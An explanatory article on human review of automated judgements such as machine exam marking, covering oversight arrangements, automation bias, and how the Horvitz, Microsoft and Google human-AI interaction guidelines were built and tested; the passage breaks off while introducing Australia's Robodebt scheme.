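# Human-AI interaction guidelines and human review of automated judgements

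## What does it mean for a person to oversee an automated judgement?

An automated judgement is a machine's assessment of a person or a case, such as an exam grade, a diagnosis, a score for the risk that someone will reoffend, or a finding that a family qualifies for a benefit. Human oversight means that a person monitors the machine, evaluates its output and can step in. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems, and institutions such as exam boards have their own rules about it. Designers have also written guidelines for human-AI interaction, which are recommendations on how an AI system should behave towards its users. These guidelines are relevant to oversight when a reviewer, the person who checks an automated judgement, uses a screen to accept or change it.

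### A thousand exam scripts

Suppose a machine marks 1,000 exam scripts, getting 900 right and 100 wrong, and a teacher reviews the marks. In a real case, described in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026), Anthropic's coding agent marked sixty handwritten mid-term papers, in a mix of Arabic and English, from a computer graphics course in Saudi Arabia. Ten copies of the model worked in parallel and finished in about 45 minutes. AlGhamdi, who teaches the course, also marked twenty of the papers by hand. The two sets of totals correlated at 0.97 and differed by an average of 0.85 marks on an exam worth 20. The machine's totals were 0.68 marks higher on average. It did worst on hand-drawn answers, and it sometimes gave credit for a keyword when the student had not shown they understood the concept.

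Two competent teachers can disagree about what mark an essay deserves. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reported that when Texas school districts sued over machine marking, the judge observed that a second marking shows whether the machine and a person agree, but not which was right. In the example, a mark therefore counts as wrong if a panel of experienced markers, with time to discuss the script, would reject it, though real schools almost never have such a panel.

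### Four ways to arrange the work

The same machine and the same teacher can stand in quite different relations.

| Arrangement | Who settles the mark | If the teacher does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | The teacher, with the machine's suggestion to hand | No mark exists |
| Approval before each decision takes effect | The machine, once the teacher signs | The marks wait |
| Supervision of a running system | The machine, unless the teacher steps in | The marks go out |
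| Solely automated decision with later appeal | The machine, unless someone complains | The marks go out and stand |

In decision support, a machine recommends a decision and a person formally makes it. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) treats machine marking this way, with the model proposing scores and feedback and the instructor remaining responsible for the grade. *PyEvalAI* (2025) describes a small trial of a marking tool for programming exercises in which tutors actually decided. They kept the machine's score for 182 of 277 solutions and changed it for the other 95. But the arrangement doesn't ensure that tutors exercise this judgement. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warned in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that when an operator accepts an output mainly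 because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

Approval looks similar on the screen, but the machine has already set the mark and the teacher only says yes or no. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this a gate, meaning that nothing comes out without the person. They contrast it with a switch, where the system runs by default and a person can stop or redirect it. If the teacher falls ill, a gate leaves 1,000 students waiting for their results, while a switch lets 1,000 unchecked marks go out. At two minutes a script, the teacher needs 33 hours to approve them all. At ten seconds she needs less than three, but she won't have read the essays. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when volume is high.

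A teacher supervising an automated marking system while it runs watches averages, odd patterns and perhaps a sample of scripts, and intervenes when something looks wrong. Baum and Laux sort supervision by whether the person can act before a particular output takes effect. If the school holds all the marks for a week and the teacher goes through them before release, she can still correct them. If she reads a log afterwards, she can only improve the next round. She can also set limits in advance, for instance that no script longer than a page may get a zero unless a person has looked at it.

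Such a rule would have been useful in Massachusetts, where a machine marks the state's school essays and people mark 10% of them a second time. In 2025 a technical fault produced wrong scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 essays. According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a teacher in Lowell noticed the problem while the results were still preliminary. One essay had received zero out of seven, and the district's assistant superintendent gave it a six. If the 10% was chosen at random, about 140 of the faulty essays already had a human mark. But 140 unusual pairs of marks among 75,000 are easy to miss among the ordinary disagreements between markers.

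The remaining type is the solely automated decision, which is made without meaningful human involvement (European data protection law has its own test for this). The teacher reads a script only if somebody appeals. Most written answers in the Texas state tests come close to this. Under the rules in the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), a scoring engine marks every English-language answer first. Human scorers then mark at least a quarter of the answers, along with those that look unusual or on which the engine has low confidence, and the human score stands. Sending people only some of the cases, usually those on which the machine is least certain, is called selective review. A person scores the remaining Texas answers only if a parent or district requests a rescore, which costs $50 unless the score changes.

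Those requests have risen sharply, to 64,489 in the spring of 2026 (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*). Human scorers raised more than 13,300 reading scores. The engine had first marked 58% of these, and people had marked the other 42%. The engine marks roughly three quarters of all answers, so human marking is, if anything, over-represented among the corrections. However, people also mark the borderline answers, which are the easiest to dispute.

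Appeals tend to correct only marks that are too low. Texas never lowers a score on review, and students have no reason to pay $50 to challenge a mark that is too high. If half of the 100 wrong marks in the example are too high, appeals can fix at most 50 of them, and fewer if the machine tends to mark generously, as AlGhamdi's did. In England, the exams regulator Ofqual (2026) states that using AI as the sole marker breaches its regulations for the qualifications it oversees. Its chief also told MPs that appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker (Sky News, *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat*, 2026).

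Much of the literature calls approval "human in the loop" and supervision "human on the loop", but writers use the phrases loosely. Baum and Laux point out that "in the loop" covers both a worker who labels training examples and a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation.

### Two definitions of oversight

The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. That person must have the training to supervise the system and the authority to override it, that is, to replace its judgement with another. The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" if the person's involvement improves decisions and is more than a formality, and "effective" if it tangibly improves outcomes, for example by reducing harm or increasing fairness.

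*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight by its purpose, as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people, often spread across an organisation, monitor the system and intervene, and success is measured by whether harms become less frequent and less severe.

The two definitions overlap heavily, and the Lowell teacher was not an overseer under either, since nobody had assigned the teacher that job. They differ when a school has a teacher look at the marks purely so that it can tell parents a person checks them. Under the EDPS's wording, that teacher may well be overseeing, though not meaningfully. Under Gaube and colleagues' wording, it is doubtful that this is oversight at all, because nobody set out to reduce a risk. The definitions also differ on a statistician at the exam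 board who compares marks across schools after release and has the machine retrained. The EDPS concentrates on the moment before an output takes effect and treats later audits as a support. Gaube and colleagues count the statistician as a full overseer, in a "systemic" layer alongside real-time checks and checks on legal compliance. Their wider definition suits an exam board, while the EDPS's suits a single reviewer checking a single mark.

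Baum and Laux, who are also among Gaube's co-authors, hold a stricter view. They argue that oversight proper is always a switch, so someone who must click "approve" 1,000 times does not become an overseer by clicking. The same person can be both approver and overseer, but then she is checking a process that she is part of. Some of this is a dispute about words, but in practice a school can add an approval button without gaining any oversight.

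*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which the EDPS draws on, lists four conditions for effective oversight. The teacher needs causal power, so that her correction changes the grade. She needs epistemic access, which here means the script, the marking scheme and some idea of where the machine tends to fail. She needs self-control, which a dull task can weaken by the 600th script. And she needs fitting intentions, which means wanting the marks to be right more than she wants to finish. England's grading algorithm of 2020 shows how much causal power matters. Ofqual used it to standardise school-leaving grades, and about 40% of students ended up with lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that an external advisory group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

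### How a reviewer goes wrong

Overreliance is accepting a machine's judgement when it is wrong, such as when the machine gives a good essay zero out of seven and the teacher lets the score stand. Underreliance is rejecting a machine's judgement when it is right, such as when the machine gives a terse but correct answer full marks and the teacher, who distrusts the machine, takes two away.

Overreliance and underreliance both matter, and underreliance can do more damage than people expect because there are so many more right marks to spoil. If the teacher corrects 60 of the 100 wrong marks (a catch rate of 60%) and spoils 30 of the 900 right ones, the students end up with 70 wrong marks, down from 100. If she corrects the same 60 but spoils 90, they end up with 130, which is more than if she had not reviewed the marks at all.

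Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output in place of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. Sterz and colleagues quote the classic definition, which describes people using the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias is a habit that can lead to overreliance, which is a result. A teacher who signs 50 marks without reading them has the habit even if all 50 happen to be right, while one who reads the zero-mark essay closely and agrees with the zero has over-relied without it.

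This makes the bias hard to measure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, had participants give one estimate unaided and another with the machine's answer in view. It counted automation bias only when the unaided estimate was right and both the machine's answer and the final answer were wrong. This is a clean test, but it detects only people who gave up a right answer and misses the teacher who never forms a view, which is arguably the worse case.

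The same experiment separately measured anchoring, the pull of the machine's number on the person's own, with a ratio:

pull = |final − first| ÷ (|final − machine| + |final − first|)

If the teacher first gives a script 10, sees the machine's 16 and settles on 14, she has moved 4 of the 6 marks between her mark and the machine's, so the pull is 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.67. A pull of 0 means she kept her own mark, and 1 means she adopted the machine's. A strong pull is not a fault in itself, because if 16 was the right mark, it brought her closer to it.

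Complementarity means that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. If the teacher would get 80 of the 1,000 scripts wrong by herself and the machine would get 100 wrong, the pair is complementary when 70 errors remain after her review. If 90 remain, review has improved on the machine, but the teacher would have done better alone. (Baum and Laux use "complementary" differently, for a person who forms her judgement independently of the machine.) Complementarity is most likely when the two make mistakes on different scripts. A machine that marks drawings badly and a teacher who reads drawings well but loses concentration on multiple choice could make up for each other's weaknesses, provided she knows which scripts need her attention. The EDPS considers it a mistake to assume that this will happen by itself, and warns that a badly designed pairing can compound the weaknesses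 of both.

Review can still be worthwhile without complementarity. Texas officials estimated that marking everything by hand would require four to five times as many human scorers and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. A school may reasonably accept 90 wrong marks instead of 80 if getting down to 80 would take the teacher a whole month.

### Where interface design comes in

All of these outcomes depend partly on the design of the screen. The teacher can find a mistake if the software puts the script beside the marking scheme and shows the points the machine awarded, but if it shows her only the number 14 and a green tick, she has nothing to check the mark against. The EDPS notes that even the colours of a display can make an operator more likely to accept a result too quickly. The teacher has to read the script if she records her own mark before the machine's appears, but she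 can skip the reading if she sees the machine's mark first. If accepting a mark takes one click and overriding it takes a written justification in three boxes, disagreeing is more work than agreeing, and she faces that choice 1,000 times.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats the interface as a way to support both parts of oversight, monitoring and intervening. Intervening can mean overwriting a decision, changing an input or passing the case to someone else. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls oversight "an organisational design problem before it is an interface one", and a Polish case that the EDPS recounts supports this view. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, and advisers had the authority to override the result. A better interface would have helped with one problem,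 which was that the system presented its output in a way that made it hard to assess. It would not have helped with the others, since advisers had too many clients and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

Interface guidelines used to concern members of the public using a product, while oversight concerned trained operators supervising an industrial plant, but the two groups increasingly overlap. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that commercial chat services tell users to check the answers, and that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, ask users for approval as they go. These users have become overseers, usually without training. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) predicts that more people will take on this role, including in everyday tasks with lower stakes. Their oversight depends mostly on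 the product's design, because they have no institution supporting them and often no second reviewer.

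## What do the established guidelines for human-AI interaction say, and how well tested are they?

For more than 25 years, designers of AI products have had written advice on how their systems should interact with users. Much of it goes back to twelve principles that Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, published in 1999. Microsoft and Google each issued longer guidance in 2019, and both have developed it since. The advice covers topics such as when a system should interrupt, how it should prepare users for its mistakes and how users can undo those mistakes. It might also help a reviewer catch a wrong mark or diagnosis, but the main studies of the guidelines did not measure whether it does.

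### When should a system act, ask or wait?

In the 1990s, researchers disagreed about whether computers should do more on their own initiative or give people better tools for doing things themselves. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz argued for combining the two. His example was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's email program Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked whether she wanted an appointment, or opened her calendar with the appointment filled in.

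LookOut chose by comparing expected utilities. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the user. Leaving aside the option of asking, there are four outcomes, because the user either wants the action or doesn't, and the system either acts or waits. Suppose they have these utilities:

| | User wants the action | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| System acts | Acting rightly: 1 | Acting wrongly: 0 |
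| System waits | Wrongly waiting: 0.4 | Rightly waiting: 1 |

Acting wrongly might mean that an unwanted calendar window covers the message. Wrongly waiting still scores 0.4, because the user can open the calendar herself. If p is the probability that she wants the action, then:

expected utility of acting = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

expected utility of waiting = p × 0.4 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − 0.6p

These are equal when p = 1 − 0.6p, which gives p = 0.625. Above that threshold the system should act, and below it the system should wait. For any four utilities, let B be the benefit of acting when the user wants it (acting rightly minus wrongly waiting) and C the cost of acting when she doesn't (rightly waiting minus acting wrongly). As long as both are positive, the threshold is:

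p* = C ÷ (B + C)

Here B is 0.6 and C is 1, and 1 ÷ 1.6 is again 0.625.

If LookOut emailed an invitation to a client instead of just opening a window, acting wrongly would be much worse, say −3, so C would rise to 4 and the threshold to 4 ÷ 4.6, or about 0.87. (Horvitz put his utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, but stretching or shifting the scale doesn't change the threshold.) Horvitz noted that the threshold should also rise when the user is deep in another task, since an unwanted action is then worse for her, and fall when she is in a hurry and needs the help.

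Asking the user is usually better than taking a wrong action but worse than taking the right one, because she has to stop and answer. Suppose asking has a utility of 0.9 if she wants the action and 0.8 if she doesn't. With the first set of utilities, the system should wait when p is below about 0.29, ask when p is between 0.29 and 0.89, and act when p is higher. With the client invitation, the upper threshold rises to about 0.97 and the lower one stays the same. So when a mistaken action would do more harm, the system should ask in some cases where it would otherwise have acted.

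This is a good argument for involving a person, but it relies on the person knowing the answer. LookOut asked people what they themselves wanted, whereas a teacher using a marking machine that asks whether 14 is the right mark can only answer by reading the script. If she says yes every time, asking has the same result as acting, only later, so asking is never the best choice. The rule also relies on an accurate p. A system that estimates p at 0.98 when it is really 0.8 will send the client invitations it should have asked about first.

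Several of Horvitz's other principles cover how a system should handle uncertainty and wrong guesses. For example, users should be able to start and stop the automated service easily and refine its results. A system should also do less when it is less sure. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz's team measured how long several users read a message before turning to their calendars, and used this to decide when LookOut should offer help. But he didn't report comparing people working with and without LookOut, so the principles rested on argument and the experience of building the system.

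Horvitz's principles have nonetheless lasted well. In slides for a course on interaction design, Mutlu calls Horvitz's paper the foundational framework for proactive systems. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes AI as becoming a "proactive partner" in 2025. An agent that can spend money or send messages needs a sound rule for when to act even more than LookOut did.

### The 18 Microsoft guidelines

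*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condensed two decades of design advice into 18 guidelines. Horvitz was a co-author, and eight of the guidelines correspond to his principles. All 18 fall into four groups according to when they matter to the user. The right-hand column below applies each one to an imaginary tool that marks exams.

| When | Guideline | In a tool that marks exams |
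|---|---|---|
| Initially | G1. Make clear what the system can do | The start page lists the question types it can mark |
| | G2. Make clear how well the system can do what it can do | The start page gives its error rate |
| During interaction | G3. Time services based on context | Suggestions appear when the teacher finishes reading, not halfway through |
| | G4. Show contextually relevant information | The marking scheme for question 3 sits beside the answer to question 3 |
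| | G5. Match relevant social norms | Comments to students are polite |
| | G6. Mitigate social biases | Dialect doesn't lower a physics mark |
| When wrong | G7. Support efficient invocation | The teacher can request a suggested mark for any answer |
| | G8. Support efficient dismissal | She can hide the suggestion |
| | G9. Support efficient correction | She can change one point without re-entering the others |
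| | G10. Scope services when in doubt | The tool offers a range, or no mark, for an illegible answer |
| | G11. Make clear why the system did what it did | It shows which sentences earned which points |
| Over time | G12. Remember recent interactions | It reopens at the script she left |
| | G13. Learn from user behavior | It picks up the abbreviations she accepts |
| | G14. Update and adapt cautiously | Its standards don't change in the middle of an exam |
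| | G15. Encourage granular feedback | She can flag a single comment as wrong |
| | G16. Convey the consequences of user actions | It tells her whether a correction will affect other scripts |
| | G17. Provide global controls | She can switch off the marking of drawings |
| | G18. Notify users about changes | It tells her when the supplier updates the model |

G1 and G2 concern what people should know before they rely on a system. In the 2019 study, one activity tracker followed G1 by listing everything it measured. A navigation app violated G2 by giving arrival times without indicating how accurate they were. A reviewer needs both kinds of information, but an overall error rate doesn't tell her where to look. Suppose a machine gets 100 of 1,000 marks wrong, and half of the wrong marks are on the 100 scripts that contain drawings. A teacher who knows this can check 50 of the wrong marks by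 reading those 100 scripts, but she would have to read the other 900 to check the rest. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) uses descriptions of how a system performs on particular groups of cases to help people judge when to accept its output and when to override it.

G8 is about dismissing an output, and G9 is about correcting it. One participant in the study could get rid of autocomplete suggestions only by closing the whole keyboard, which violated G8. Another praised a search engine that changed the spelling of a query but offered the original with one click, in line with G9. An activity tracker allowed users to delete a wrong step count but not to fix it. For a reviewer, easy correction makes it easier to override the system. Easy dismissal is useful but risky, because a tool may also show warnings, such as a note that a mark looks far too low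 for the length of the answer, and a tired teacher will dismiss them if it takes only one tap.

G10 is closest to Horvitz's rule. Under G10, a system that is uncertain should ask the user to clarify or offer a more limited service. An autocomplete feature did this by listing three or four words to choose from instead of inserting one. The official description of G10 covers uncertainty about "a user's goals", but a marking machine is rarely uncertain about those, because the teacher wants correct marks. It is uncertain about whether the student understood the concept. A designer can easily extend G10 to cover this, as selective review does, but the extension gives no protection when the machine is confident and wrong.

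Under G11, users should be able to find out why the system did what it did, but the study's participants often couldn't. One wrote that a navigation app always called its route the best without giving the criteria. A reviewer could use an explanation to check a judgement, but she could also take its presence as a reason not to check. A later section covers whether explanations help reviewers.

G14 and G16 matter once a reviewer has worked with a system for some time. A shopper in the study had looked at many tennis balls, but after he clicked on one camera, all his recommendations switched to electronics. Such a sudden change is a nuisance in a shop but would be worse in a marking tool. After 300 scripts, a teacher may have learned that the machine gives too much credit for keywords. If the supplier changes the model overnight, she'll keep checking the keywords and miss whatever the new version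 gets wrong. G16 matters because, if the machine learns from her corrections, a mistaken one could distort the marks of students whose work she never opens. She needs to know that before deciding how carefully to check.

Several of the 18 guidelines make it easier for a reviewer to reject or change an output, but none deals with accepting one too easily. A marking tool could therefore follow all of them and still have a large "accept all" button.

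### How Microsoft made and tested them

Amershi and colleagues started with 168 recommendations from industry guidelines, public articles and research papers. Three members of the team sorted them into 35 concepts. They then reduced these to 20 guidelines by dropping concepts that were too vague to design for ("build trust"), too specific to one kind of product ("establish that the bot is not human") or not particular to AI.

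Eleven team members each spent an hour looking for places where 13 products and features applied or violated these guidelines. The team then merged, split and removed guidelines until 18 remained. Two of the merged guidelines are important for human review: "informing the user when to take control" and "fallback to a human where appropriate". The team found few examples of either, decided that they were instances of G10 and removed them from the list. It also dropped advice to be especially conservative at the beginning, because inspectors couldn't see it in an interface. Both decisions make sense for shopping sites and photo albums, but a school that adopts a marking machine would want to know exactly when a teacher takes over, and it might well want a teacher to read everything in the first year.

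For the main test, the team used mailing lists at a large software company to recruit 49 people with experience in designing or studying interfaces. The test covered 20 popular products, two in each of ten categories: online shops, navigation, music recommenders, activity trackers, autocomplete, social networks, email, voice assistants, photo organisers and web search. Each participant examined one feature of one product, looked for examples of every guideline, and rated each example on a five-point scale from "clearly violated" to "clearly applied".

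After removing duplicates and misunderstandings, the team had 785 responses: 313 applications, 277 violations, 89 neutral ratings and 106 judgements that a guideline did not apply. Participants found examples of every guideline in every product category, except G10 in social networks and G14 in activity trackers. Some participants said these two are hard to observe in a single session. G2, G11 and G17 stood out as relevant but not widely implemented.

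The team counted both applications and violations as evidence that a guideline is relevant, which is reasonable because a product can only break a rule that applies to it. But this method could not show that following the guidelines helps, and nobody measured whether people did better, or were happier, with the 313 good examples than with the 277 bad ones. The payment scheme may also have slightly inflated the counts, because it gave participants a small incentive to find an example rather than answer "does not apply". They received a gift card worth $50, rising to $70 with the number of applications or violations they documented with screenshots.

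The participants also rated the guidelines for clarity and found G5 and G6, on social norms and biases, the least clear. One person thought that a navigation app could not be biased, while another noticed that the walking times in one assumed a healthy user. The team rewrote nine guidelines and showed the old and new wordings to 11 experts, who preferred the new version of all but G15. Five of the 11 still found it hard to tell G1 and G2 apart. This is a slight worry for human review, because telling a teacher that a system can mark essays is quite different from telling them that it marks essays correctly nine times out of ten.

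Microsoft's announcement, *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design*, says the team developed and tested the guidelines on products with graphical interfaces. The team did not intend them as a simple checklist and expected that specialised high-stakes uses might need extensions or changes.

### Google's guidebook and newer guidance

In the same month that Microsoft's researchers presented their paper, Google's People + AI Research team (PAIR) published the *People + AI Guidebook* (2019), which has a broader scope. Its six chapters follow the development of a product. The first covers identifying what users need and whether AI suits the task, the second covers choosing data, and a later one covers introducing people to the system and preparing them for changes in it. A 2021 update added design patterns, which are short pieces of practical guidance with examples.

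Amershi and colleagues deliberately left out anything that an inspector could not see on the screen. Google's guidebook includes decisions made before an interface exists, such as the choice of a reward function, which defines what counts as success for the machine. Such decisions can matter more to a reviewer than any feature of the interface. If developers reward a marking machine for agreeing with past markers, it will learn their leniency as well as their skill, and a teacher reviewing its marks will then have to find errors that look just like ordinary marking.

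Google's *People-centered AI*, a session for developers, presented a later update of the guidebook for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Design Principles FTW's *Principles for AI design by PAIR* (2025) lists five principles from the guidebook:

- Design for the appropriate level of user autonomy.
- Align AI with real-world behaviors.
- Treat safety as an evolving endeavor.
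- Adapt AI with user feedback.
- Create helpful AI that enhances work and play.

The first of these is Horvitz's question of when to act, applied to the whole product. Designers should consider the user's task and expertise and the effort of steering the system, and for some tasks they should leave control entirely with the user. Under Google's principle, a school can decide in advance that a machine will never set a final mark, whatever its confidence, instead of applying Horvitz's threshold to each case.

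The third principle is that people will come to use a product for harder tasks than its designers planned, so its safeguards have to adapt. This advice is also useful for reviewers, because a tool that a school bought to check spelling tests may end up marking history essays with the same approval screen.

Guidance for generative AI has also had to address output that varies between attempts. *39 Principles for Designing Human–AI Interaction*, from the blog syntaxstream, combines Microsoft's guidelines with Google's guidebook and six principles from IBM. Its summary of the Google and IBM material includes designing for variability and showing where content came from. Its own framework adds that an interface should help users verify important outputs and limit the system's autonomy where the stakes require it. Those two recommendations are closer to human oversight than most of the 2019 list,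 but they are one blogger's synthesis and not the result of any test.

Microsoft's list has changed less. The company's current page for designers, *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, still has the same number of guidelines, but now includes a library of examples and a workbook for teams to decide which guidelines to apply and how.

Google's guidebook is based mostly on professional experience. It draws on data and insights from more than a hundred Google employees and outside experts, and on academic research. That is a respectable basis for advice, but it doesn't show how well the advice works once a team adopts it. Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*, noted that there had been little research even on whether practitioners used such guidelines.

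### Does following a guideline change anything for users?

The broadest test is by Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*. Two of the four authors also helped write the guidelines. The team ran a separate online survey for each of the 18 guidelines, with 1,300 participants in total. Each participant read short descriptions of two imaginary office products, which were identical except that one followed the guideline and the other violated it. Half the descriptions said the product worked well most of the time, and half said it only sometimes did. Participants rated both products on qualities such as trust and usefulness, then chose the one they would rather use.

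Sixteen of the surveys produced usable results. Across these, 904 of 1,043 people (87%) preferred the product that followed the guideline. The results for the guidelines most relevant to reviewers were:

| Guideline | Difference between the two products | Preferred the one that followed it |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | A specific list of what a presentation coach comments on, or a vague promise to help | 86% |
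| G8 | A button to dismiss slide designs, or none | 92% |
| G9 | Users can edit a suggested slide layout, or can't | 93% |
| G10 | Several words to choose from when unsure, or one automatic guess | 94% |
| G11 | An explanation is available for a suggested chart, or isn't | 98% |
| G14 | Part of a menu adapts, or all of it does | 81% |
| G2, G16 | The survey failed to make the difference clear | No result |

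These majorities are large, but people were often choosing between a product with a useful button and the same product without it, so the ratings are more informative. Li and colleagues measured each effect as the share of the variation in ratings that the guideline accounted for, and called a share of 0.26 or more large. Being able to edit a suggestion (G9) had a large effect, 0.32, on how much people felt in control. Listing the coach's abilities (G1) had no statistically significant effect on any rating, even though most people preferred the product that listed them.

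For G11, the description stated only that an explanation was available, and participants never saw one. Even so, it had medium effects on how trustworthy and reliable they found the product (0.14 for each). Li and colleagues found this concerning, since it means people may trust a system merely because it offers an explanation. The gain in trust was also very slightly greater for the product that worked less well. This should concern a school that wants teachers to catch wrong marks, because extra trust helps a reviewer only when the machine is right.

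In the failed survey for G2, the product that followed the guideline offered "designs you might like", and the other offered "designs you will like". Of the 60 people whose answers counted, 22 could not tell the two apart. Another 20 noticed the changed word but did not take it as a sign of how well the product worked. In the 2019 study, a participant had given almost the same wording, a music service's "we think you'll like", as a clear application of G2. So design professionals can recognise a hedge as a statement about accuracy when most ordinary users do not. Teachers are unlikely to learn much from a label such as "suggested mark" about how often the suggestions are wrong.

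Not everyone preferred the products that followed the guidelines. For G4, 39% preferred an acronym tool that always gave standard dictionary definitions over one that picked definitions relevant to their workplace. Some of them wanted to see every option, and others worried about errors or privacy. For G5, a quarter preferred a writing assistant that bluntly announced a mistake over one that politely suggested a change, and some of them took the bluntness as a sign of confidence. People may judge a machine's accuracy by its tone, so the wording on a review screen needs some care.

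Li and colleagues acknowledged that reading about a product is no substitute for using it. In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) gave people a working system, in an experiment that was close to a direct test of G2. The system was an email assistant that highlighted meeting requests, like a simpler LookOut. They deliberately made it right about only half of the emails, whereas people in a pretest had expected about 75%. They then tried three ways of preparing users: a gauge showing the 50% accuracy, examples of how the assistant decided, and a slider that let users choose between more and fewer highlights.

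In the first study, with 116 people in the final analysis, those who saw the gauge expected accuracy to be 11.5 percentage points lower than those who did not. But on average they still expected more than 50%, minutes after the gauge had shown them 50%. G2 is evidently hard to satisfy even when users are given a plain number.

In the second study, 325 people each handled 20 emails using one of two versions of the assistant. Both versions were right on ten emails. One made eight false alarms and missed two meeting requests, while the other made two false alarms and missed eight requests. People preferred the version with more false alarms and judged it about 13 percentage points more accurate. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected the opposite, in line with a common belief among designers. They suggest the result was probably because users could ignore a false highlight, but had to read more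 carefully and enter the meeting by hand when the assistant missed a request.

Preparing users for the machine's errors made a difference only for the version that missed more requests. People who saw one of the three techniques rated that version 5.23 on average on a seven-point scale of acceptance, against 4.56 for those who saw none, and were also more satisfied with it. However, the techniques made no significant difference to how accurately or quickly people handled their emails.

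One shouldn't read too much into this result, because users spent an average of 15 seconds looking at the gauge, the examples or the slider, and none of these identified which particular highlights were wrong. Information about where the assistant failed might have worked better. But the result shows that a design can improve people's experience without changing their accuracy, and most of the evidence for the guidelines concerns experience.

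### When somebody else bears the error

In nearly all of these studies, the system's mistakes affect the person using it, who hears the wrong song, for example, or gets stuck in traffic. Users usually notice these mistakes and have good reason to correct them, so making correction easy helps.

By contrast, if a machine gives a student 9 for an essay that deserved 14 and the teacher reviewing it approves the mark, nothing bad happens to the teacher, and the student may never know the mark was wrong. An interface that follows G9 would let the teacher correct the mark quickly, but she has to notice the error first, which she can only do by reading the essay.

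User satisfaction can also be a poor guide to which errors a system should make. People liked the email assistant with more false alarms because they could easily ignore them. A teacher might also rate a plagiarism detector tuned this way highly, since it rarely misses a cheat and she can dismiss the false accusations. But if she is busy and accepts some of them without checking, innocent students suffer. Kocielnik and colleagues similarly advised designers of high-stakes systems, such as cancer screening, to consider how severe the consequences of each error are rather than how much work it makes for the user.

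The same problem affects Horvitz's threshold. LookOut's users could set the utilities themselves, which is reasonable when a wrong action affects only their own screen. Suppose a marking machine releases a mark if its confidence is above the threshold and otherwise holds it for a teacher. If the school counts only the teacher's inconvenience, releasing a wrong mark might score 0, which gives a threshold of 0.625. If it also counts the student's lost university place, releasing a wrong mark might score −3, which raises the threshold to 0.87. At 75% confidence, the machine would release the mark in the first case and hold it in the second. The student has no say in which scores the school uses.

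Amershi and colleagues wrote that a system could follow every guideline and still seriously affect people's lives or livelihoods, and that areas such as surgery and finance might need their own guidelines. Li and colleagues left healthcare products and autonomous vehicles out of their surveys because they thought experts, not consumers, should evaluate such products.

The 2019 study therefore supports only the claim that the guidelines are understandable and apply to a wide range of consumer products. The later experiments add that people tend to prefer products that follow them. Some of the guidelines might plausibly also help a reviewer, especially G2 if it comes with details of where the machine fails, and G9 because it makes overriding the machine easier. G11 could help or hinder. Testing this would take a different kind of experiment, in which teachers review marks that include known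 errors. The researchers would tell half of the teachers beforehand that the machine marks drawings badly, then count how many wrong marks each group corrected and how many right marks it made wrong.

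## Why keep a human reviewer when much is at stake?

The usual reason for having a person check an automated judgement is that machines make mistakes. There must be other reasons too, because many people would object to a computer sending someone to prison without a hearing even if it had never been wrong. At least five arguments support having a reviewer, and they require different things of her. Australia's Robodebt scheme and England's 2020 exam grades, both public failures, help show where a reviewer could have made a difference.

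### Two failures

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme popularly known as Robodebt to claim back welfare payments. The payments depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the government took annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a woman claims benefit for 13 fortnights while she has no work, then stops claiming and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Her income for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, she appears to have received $450 too much in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, a total debt of $5,850, when she actually owes nothing.

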